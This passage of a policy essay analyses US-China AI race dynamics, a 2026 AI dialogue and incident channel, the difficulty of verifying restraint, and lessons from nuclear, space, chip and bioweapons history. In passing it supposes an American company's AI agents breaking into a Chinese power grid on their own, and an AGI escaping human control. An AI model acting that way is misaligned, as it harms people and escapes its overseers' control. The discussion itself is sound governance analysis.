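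Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, a state should hold back as long as there is more than a one-third chance that its rival will. If the official puts the chance that China is racing at 31%, the chance of Chinese restraint is 69% and the United States should hold back. At 72%, the chance of restraint falls to 28% and the United States should race. An official who treated ordinary PLA purchases like a secret training site would therefore mistakenly choose to race.

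China would then see that America really was racing. Chinese officials who had expected American restraint would have to change their minds, and might recommend a crash programme. American spies would find the programme and report that the original fear had been correct. This is a security dilemma. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story of a race becomes widely accepted.

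Chip controls may already have had this effect. Washington presents them as a way to protect its lead, but Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back and puts more effort into making its own chips. Washington can then read that effort as preparation for a contest. The controls can't be the only cause of the effort, though, because Beijing was funding a domestic chip industry long before 2022.

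Dismissing the evidence would be risky too, because a country that wrongly assumed China was showing restraint could be the only one holding back. Governments should save a strong response for evidence that would be surprising if China weren't racing.

### A dialogue and an incident channel

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese version used "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "in November".

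Neither text defines "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether it would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. The Hugging Face attack suggests why these questions matter. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid on their own, Beijing would at first see only an attack from the United States, and a quick, believable explanation could prevent retaliation.

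Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that such a channel requires each government to first make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on how bad an incident must be before one tells the other, and find technical staff to handle the reports. The United States has only just begun this work, through the Super Intelligence Force.

A US-Chinese military working group on crisis communication met for the first time on 2 and 3 November in Washington, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A channel between the two militaries may fail in a crisis because either side can suspend it, as Beijing did with a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

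Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out "major military actions" autonomously. But no written statement after the talks included the promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI should always remain under human control. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing.

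By early December there was no public report of a separate session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects more talks but thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also believes Trump is willing to talk partly because Trump is confident of the American lead. If so, a Chinese model that matched the best American ones could make talks less likely just when both countries had more to fear.

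### Checking restraint

An incident channel would let the two governments exchange warnings, but it wouldn't let either check that the other was holding back. The Shenzhen promise would be especially hard to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A drone that needs a human's permission to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can remove that requirement. Even without cheating, an army could satisfy the wording by having an officer approve every recommendation in two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the PLA wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies, which would put such an officer under great pressure to approve quickly.

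A limit on training would be easier to check, but inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. The United States doesn't reliably know where even its own exported chips are. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with diverting about $2.5 billion worth of American technology to China, including servers containing Nvidia chips. Nvidia has software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but its use is optional. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may add to its annual defence policy bill, would make location checks compulsory.

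That law is meant to catch smugglers, but the same technology could help verify an agreement. It would cover only American chips, and China would be unlikely to trust an American tracking system. As China moves to its own chips, a larger share of its computing power will fall outside any such system. Rendall and colleagues add that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement based on counting chips would therefore work best in the near future, while China still depends partly on foreign chips and training still needs enormous clusters.

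The incident channel could modestly help each government judge whether to trust the other, because each side's spies will learn of some of the other's accidents independently. If Beijing accurately reported an accident that American intelligence had already detected, Washington would have a reason to believe its next report. If Beijing stayed silent about several such accidents, Washington would know not to rely on its word about anything larger.

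## What earlier military technologies show

Governments have often had to guess at a rival's secret work. In 1942 American leaders feared that Germany was ahead in a race for the atomic bomb, and around 1960 many believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. They were wrong both times. Cases like these help test claims about China and AGI. They also bear on whether a state could beat private companies to AGI, and on whether racing makes a technology more dangerous.

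### Who got there first

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) compares the American, British, German, Soviet and Japanese efforts to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of atoms that powers a bomb, in December 1938. Physicists in Britain were the first to show that a practical bomb might need only a little uranium. But the Americans finished first, because from September 1942 they spent far more than anyone else. Their programme cost $1.83 billion, of which they spent only about $15 million before making a major commitment. Spending peaked at about 0.4% of GDP in 1944, and about 125,000 people worked on the project that June.

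Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to factories. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the kind a uranium bomb needs, and the complex that separated it, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, took about 60% of the budget. Scientific work took only 8%. The government also paid for several solutions to the same problem, because time was scarcer than money. It developed a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb side by side, and dropped them on Japan three days apart.

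No company would have built the bomb on its own. It had no civilian customers, and until the first one exploded nobody could be sure that the money would produce anything. DuPont, which built the main plutonium plant, took a fee of one dollar because it didn't want a reputation for profiting from weapons. Only a government at war could pay the whole cost, get the project priority with every supplier, and persuade so many leading physicists to live at a guarded site in the desert.

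AI developers also spend heavily on equipment and compete for a small number of researchers. But they can sell the models they build on the way to AGI, so they don't need a government to take all the risk. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by Martin and Halina, said around 2019 that no AI project was near the Manhattan Project's scale, but this is no longer true. The investments that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026 average a larger share of American GDP per company than the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Not all of that is for AI, but it shows that private companies can spend on this scale in peacetime.

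Two of Martin and Halina's other points hold up better. Physicists already understood fission by 1942, so a crash programme to build an atomic bomb could concentrate on engineering, and after the first test nobody doubted that the bomb worked. AI researchers have no agreed theory of intelligence and no agreed test for AGI, so a government could spend a fortune without knowing exactly what to commission. Companies have the same problem, but their customers at least tell them whether a model is useful.

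The Americans kept their monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Soviet spies had shortened the gap, by one to two years according to estimates that Ord cites. One of the most valuable spies, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, came with the British team to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Ord doubts that the Americans could have finished during the war without British help, but the partnership also helped the Soviet Union catch up. This is a problem for proposals to merge the leading AI laboratories for the sake of security, because a merger could bring in spies too.

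Ord concludes that AI developers can't put off safety research until just before AGI. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, he expects key ideas to reach rivals within about two months to two years. An AI lead could disappear even faster, because someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it, whereas the Soviet Union had to build reactors and factories before it could use what its spies had learned.

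The American monopoly on nuclear weapons didn't let the United States dominate the Soviet Union. Soviet troops stayed in Eastern Europe, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948. This is some evidence against the idea that the first state to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. But the Americans had few bombs at first, and a superintelligence might improve much faster than they could build more bombs.

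The integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one chip, came from companies. Jack Kilby demonstrated one at Texas Instruments in September 1958, and a few months later Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor devised a version that was easier to manufacture. The armed forces badly wanted smaller electronics, but they had put their research money into other designs. The Army paid RCA to develop stackable modules, and the Air Force funded a more ambitious scheme called molecular electronics, but neither became the standard.

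Military and space orders then turned the invention into an industry. The Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft both needed small, light computers, and their builders would pay more than any commercial customer would. The figures in the table come from John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971).

| Year | American production of integrated circuits | Average price | Defence and space share |
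|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $8.33 | 72% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% |

Noyce took the orders but avoided military research contracts because he wanted to set his own engineers' goals. According to Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022), such contracts never paid for more than 4% of Fairchild's research budget. Today's AI companies similarly develop a general product that the armed forces buy. But in 1962 the government was the chip makers' whole market, whereas the leading AI developers already have a mass market in which the Pentagon is a minor customer. Defence orders therefore can't create a market for AI as they did for chips.

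A state can also come first with very little work. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and told Simon Singh, for *The Code Book* (1999), that it had taken him half an hour. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same basic idea, now called public-key cryptography, in the United States in 1976. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a method much like Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ did not disclose its work publicly until December 1997.

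The British government gained little from inventing public-key cryptography first. Computers in the early 1970s were too slow to make the method practical, so GCHQ set it aside, and the published version went on to protect payments on the internet. A small secret team with a clever idea for AGI could face the same problem if it lacked the chips to put the idea into practice.

In these cases, the state got to the technology first when nobody else had a reason to pay for it or when the work cost almost nothing. Frontier AI is expensive and has many paying customers, so the integrated circuit is the closest parallel of the three. That could change if investors stopped funding it or a government banned sales of the most capable models.

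### What haste did to safety

An accident during a race doesn't prove that the race caused it. Secret projects have few outside critics, and new machines fail in unexpected ways even when nobody is in a hurry.

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the air. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy, which would make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. This could happen only if the reactions produced energy faster than the hot air lost it. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, recalled checking the idea and finding it "just incredibly unlikely". Teller and the laboratory's future director, Robert Oppenheimer, soon agreed, and a colleague, Emil Konopinski, later did more careful calculations.

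Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report on this work by three of the project's scientists, who found that the energy losses always exceeded the gains. Even with assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains at more than 100 billion degrees. That is far hotter than any bomb they were considering could make the air, and the margin was much wider at lower temperatures. But they wrote that the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, and they recommended further work. The first atomic test, code-named Trinity, had already taken place in New Mexico a year earlier.

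It is unclear how much risk the project's leaders would have accepted. Arthur Compton, who was Oppenheimer's superior in 1942, discussed the question with the writer Pearl Buck in 1959. According to Horgan's account of her article, Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. Inside Science gives her figure as three in one million, which is about nine times higher. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance at all.

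Racing did little harm here. The scientists had three years between Teller's question and the test, and they used some of that time to check. Ord is more worried about secrecy, because outsiders could not review the calculations and the people who made them wanted the bomb to go ahead. He points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when American scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing to the explosion, and the bomb was three times as powerful as they had predicted. This shows that experts can leave out an important reaction, although a threefold error in a bomb's yield would not have been enough to ignite the air.

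Ord would have liked a second team to work on the problem separately and a "red team" to argue against the test. An AI laboratory could set up both teams, but its task would be harder than Bethe's. Nobody has an equation that compares the factors for and against loss of control, so reviewers would have to rely much more on judgement.

The Trinity test did harm through radioactive fallout. Using declassified records, the National Security Archive (2024) describes how scientists and doctors at Los Alamos warned weeks beforehand that radioactive dust could fall on nearby towns. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, cared most about secrecy. He agreed to radiation monitors and an evacuation plan partly to avoid lawsuits, and officials prepared a false story about gas shells in an exploding ammunition dump. The test, on 16 July 1945, contaminated more than 1,100 square miles. Its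 planners had overlooked several people who lived close by, including a couple and their grandson near a canyon with high radiation. Researchers have since linked the fallout to extra cases of thyroid cancer.

The test was somewhat hurried because President Truman wanted a result in time for his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, which began the next day. But Germany had surrendered in May, so the Americans were no longer racing anyone to build the first bomb. Novelty wasn't much of an excuse either, because their own experts had foreseen the fallout. Secrecy made it harder to warn the people at risk, and it would have the same effect in a military AI laboratory whether or not the laboratory was in a race.

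The space race offers clearer evidence about haste. On 27 January 1967 the American astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died when fire swept through their Apollo 1 capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, in which many materials burn fiercely, and the crew couldn't open the hatch in time. NASA's review board reported that the capsule had reached Florida with 113 significant engineering changes still to make, and engineers had ordered 623 more after it arrived.

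So many late changes suggest a rushed schedule, but overconfidence seems to have contributed at least as much as racing. NASA had flown its earlier spacecraft with pure oxygen without a fatal fire, and it didn't class the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel. Secrecy probably mattered less. The Soviet Union had concealed the death of Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut, after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber in 1961, but Americans could have learned from their own oxygen fires, including one that killed two Navy divers in 1965.

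On 24 April 1967, three months after the Apollo 1 fire, Vladimir Komarov died when the main parachute of his Soyuz 1 capsule failed to open. Asif Siddiqi's history *Challenge to Apollo* (2000) recounts that all three attempts to fly the new spacecraft without a crew had gone badly wrong. The Soviet Union hadn't sent anyone into space for two years, while the Americans had flown ten Gemini missions, and Soviet leaders wanted a success. Because the engineers already knew the spacecraft was unreliable, Soyuz 1 is much better evidence than Apollo 1 that racing can kill people.

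Both countries then stopped flying crews for about a year and a half. NASA still landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, so a country can pause for a long time and still win a race, especially if its rival has also had to stop. But the two disasters hurt only the countries that had hurried, and each had to fix its spacecraft before it could win. An AGI that escaped human control would endanger both sides and might not leave either side time to fix it.

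On or about 2 April 1979, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) let anthrax spores escape into the air, and at least 66 people died. Ken Alibek, who later helped to run the Soviet biological weapons programme, gives a second-hand account in *Biohazard* (1999). He was told that workers had removed a clogged filter from a drying machine, and that the next shift switched the machine on because nobody had recorded the removal in the logbook. If it is right, the cause was ordinary carelessness in a busy factory and had little to do with the novelty of the technology. The factory was competing with an American programme that had ended a decade earlier.

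Secrecy then made the accident worse. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (*Science*, 1994) that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that some fell ill as late as six weeks after the release. Doctors could have given people in that strip antibiotics before symptoms appeared if the army had told them the truth on the first day. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

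### How governments misread their rivals

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. German scientists had discovered fission, and their army soon had a secret nuclear project. But in June 1942 German leaders decided against a very large effort, because a bomb would take too long to affect the war. The Americans committed to such an effort three months later. German physicists had also wrongly ruled out graphite for their reactors, which left them dependent on heavy water from a single plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

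Ord is surprised by how little the Americans and British spied on the German bomb project, since fear of it was a large part of their reason for having their own. After the Normandy landings, the Americans sent a mission called Alsos to investigate it. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to one. In his book *Alsos* (1947), he recalls telling an American officer that the United States now wouldn't need to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

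The project went on at full speed. One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He later wrote that, months earlier, Groves had said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. A government that started a crash AGI programme out of fear of China might similarly find new reasons to continue if the fear proved false. Checking whether the rival has a project before starting would be easier than stopping later.

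Americans began to fear a "missile gap" in 1957, after the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND at the time, recalls in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) secret estimates that the Soviet Union would have several hundred such missiles by 1960 or 1961. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In September 1961, after American satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Ellsberg says the satellites had found only four missiles ready for use, while the United States had about 40.

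The mistake arose partly because the Soviet Union could have built many more missiles and analysts assumed that it would. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, also tended to give the highest estimates. People who now conclude that China is sprinting to AGI because it is able to try are reasoning in much the same way, and some American companies would profit if officials believed them. The correction came too late to stop the American build-up. By 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union was rapidly expanding its own force.

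Satellite photographs could settle the argument about missiles because a launch site is large and has only one purpose. Photographs of a data centre are much less informative, so an argument about an "AGI gap" could last longer.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows the danger of trusting a rival too much. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but didn't require routine inspections. The Soviet Union then expanded its programme, largely through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, estimated that about 60,000 people worked on the whole programme at its peak. Western governments were suspicious, particularly after the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, but they learned the programme's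 true scale only after another senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

Soviet officials had misread their rival too. Alibek writes that he and his colleagues didn't believe Nixon and assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme. The United States had in fact stopped, but the Soviet Union sped up anyway. This weakens the argument that a country which holds back gives its rival less reason to race. A country could also hide an AGI project in a civilian industry, perhaps more easily than the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat, although the project's electricity use might give it away.

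The United States lost very little security by giving up biological weapons, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Giving up AGI could be far more dangerous if a rival secretly built it and it proved decisive. The comparison therefore supports unilateral restraint only for technologies that a country can safely let a rival have. For other technologies, a treaty needs inspections that both sides trust.

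Intelligence agencies have also underestimated a rival's progress. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, the Central Intelligence Agency reported that the Soviets would most probably have one by mid-1953.

### Famous cases and the nuclear analogy

These examples can't show how often states win technology races or overestimate their rivals, because people remember unusual cases. Advocates of a national AGI project cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo, both of which met their technical goals. They rarely mention the American attempt to build a nuclear-powered bomber, which ran from 1946 to 1961 and cost about $1 billion without ever flying an aircraft under nuclear power. In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* wrongly reported that the Soviet Union was already flying a nuclear-powered bomber.

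Secrecy also distorts the record. In 1990, a historian would have credited public-key cryptography entirely to American academics and had to rely on disputed accounts of Sverdlovsk. Other secret successes and accidents may still be missing from the record. False alarms are easier to study than threats that nobody noticed, so the list of misread rivals may make governments look more fearful than they usually are.

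What counts as success is also debatable. Martin and Halina point out that the Manhattan Project produced working bombs but gave its scientists little say over their use. The Franck Report, which a group of those scientists wrote in 1945, advised against using the bomb in war and predicted an arms race. Martin and Halina think the electrical grid is a better comparison for AI, because private companies built it piece by piece and governments had to regulate it later. Maxwell Tabarrok similarly sees AI as an input to other products. But the comparison leaves out the danger that worries many AI researchers most, which is that AI, unlike a power grid, could act on its own.

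*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz accepts that the two technologies are very different. AI is mostly software, which inspectors can't count the way they count warheads, and private companies lead its development. Governments also agree less about AI's dangers than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. She still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because it can show which policies are likely to fail.

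Her best example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to put atomic energy under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. One of the studies she reviews concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will reject AI agreements that do the same. If so, China may reject the kind of agreement Dario Amodei wants, because he also wants democracies to stay ahead. Another study also blames growing distrust, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, so a fairer offer might have failed too.

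Hatz recognises that the nuclear age happened only once, so researchers cannot compare it with one in which the Baruch Plan was different. She adds that AI may change faster than researchers can find the right comparison for it. For example, research on the discovery of fission may be most useful before anyone has built AGI, while research on arms control may matter more afterwards.

Most of the scholars Hatz reviews don't regard AI competition as a whole as an arms race. Countries in an arms race build up particular weapons against each other, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. A Chinese hospital that buys a better diagnostic model doesn't threaten the United States the way a new missile would. Some therefore prefer the term "technology race" and borrow from studies of companies that compete for patents. She also cites work on the space race in which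 countries compete for prestige as well as security.

These scholars accept that an arms race in military AI could occur within the wider competition. Two countries that keep building more autonomous drones in response to each other would be in one, even if their companies were competing only for business customers. Arms races are harder to separate from commercial competition in the case of AGI, since the same system might do office work and plan a war. If leaders came to see AGI mainly as a weapon, they could act as earlier leaders did over the atomic bomb, even if scholars did not call the competition an arms race.
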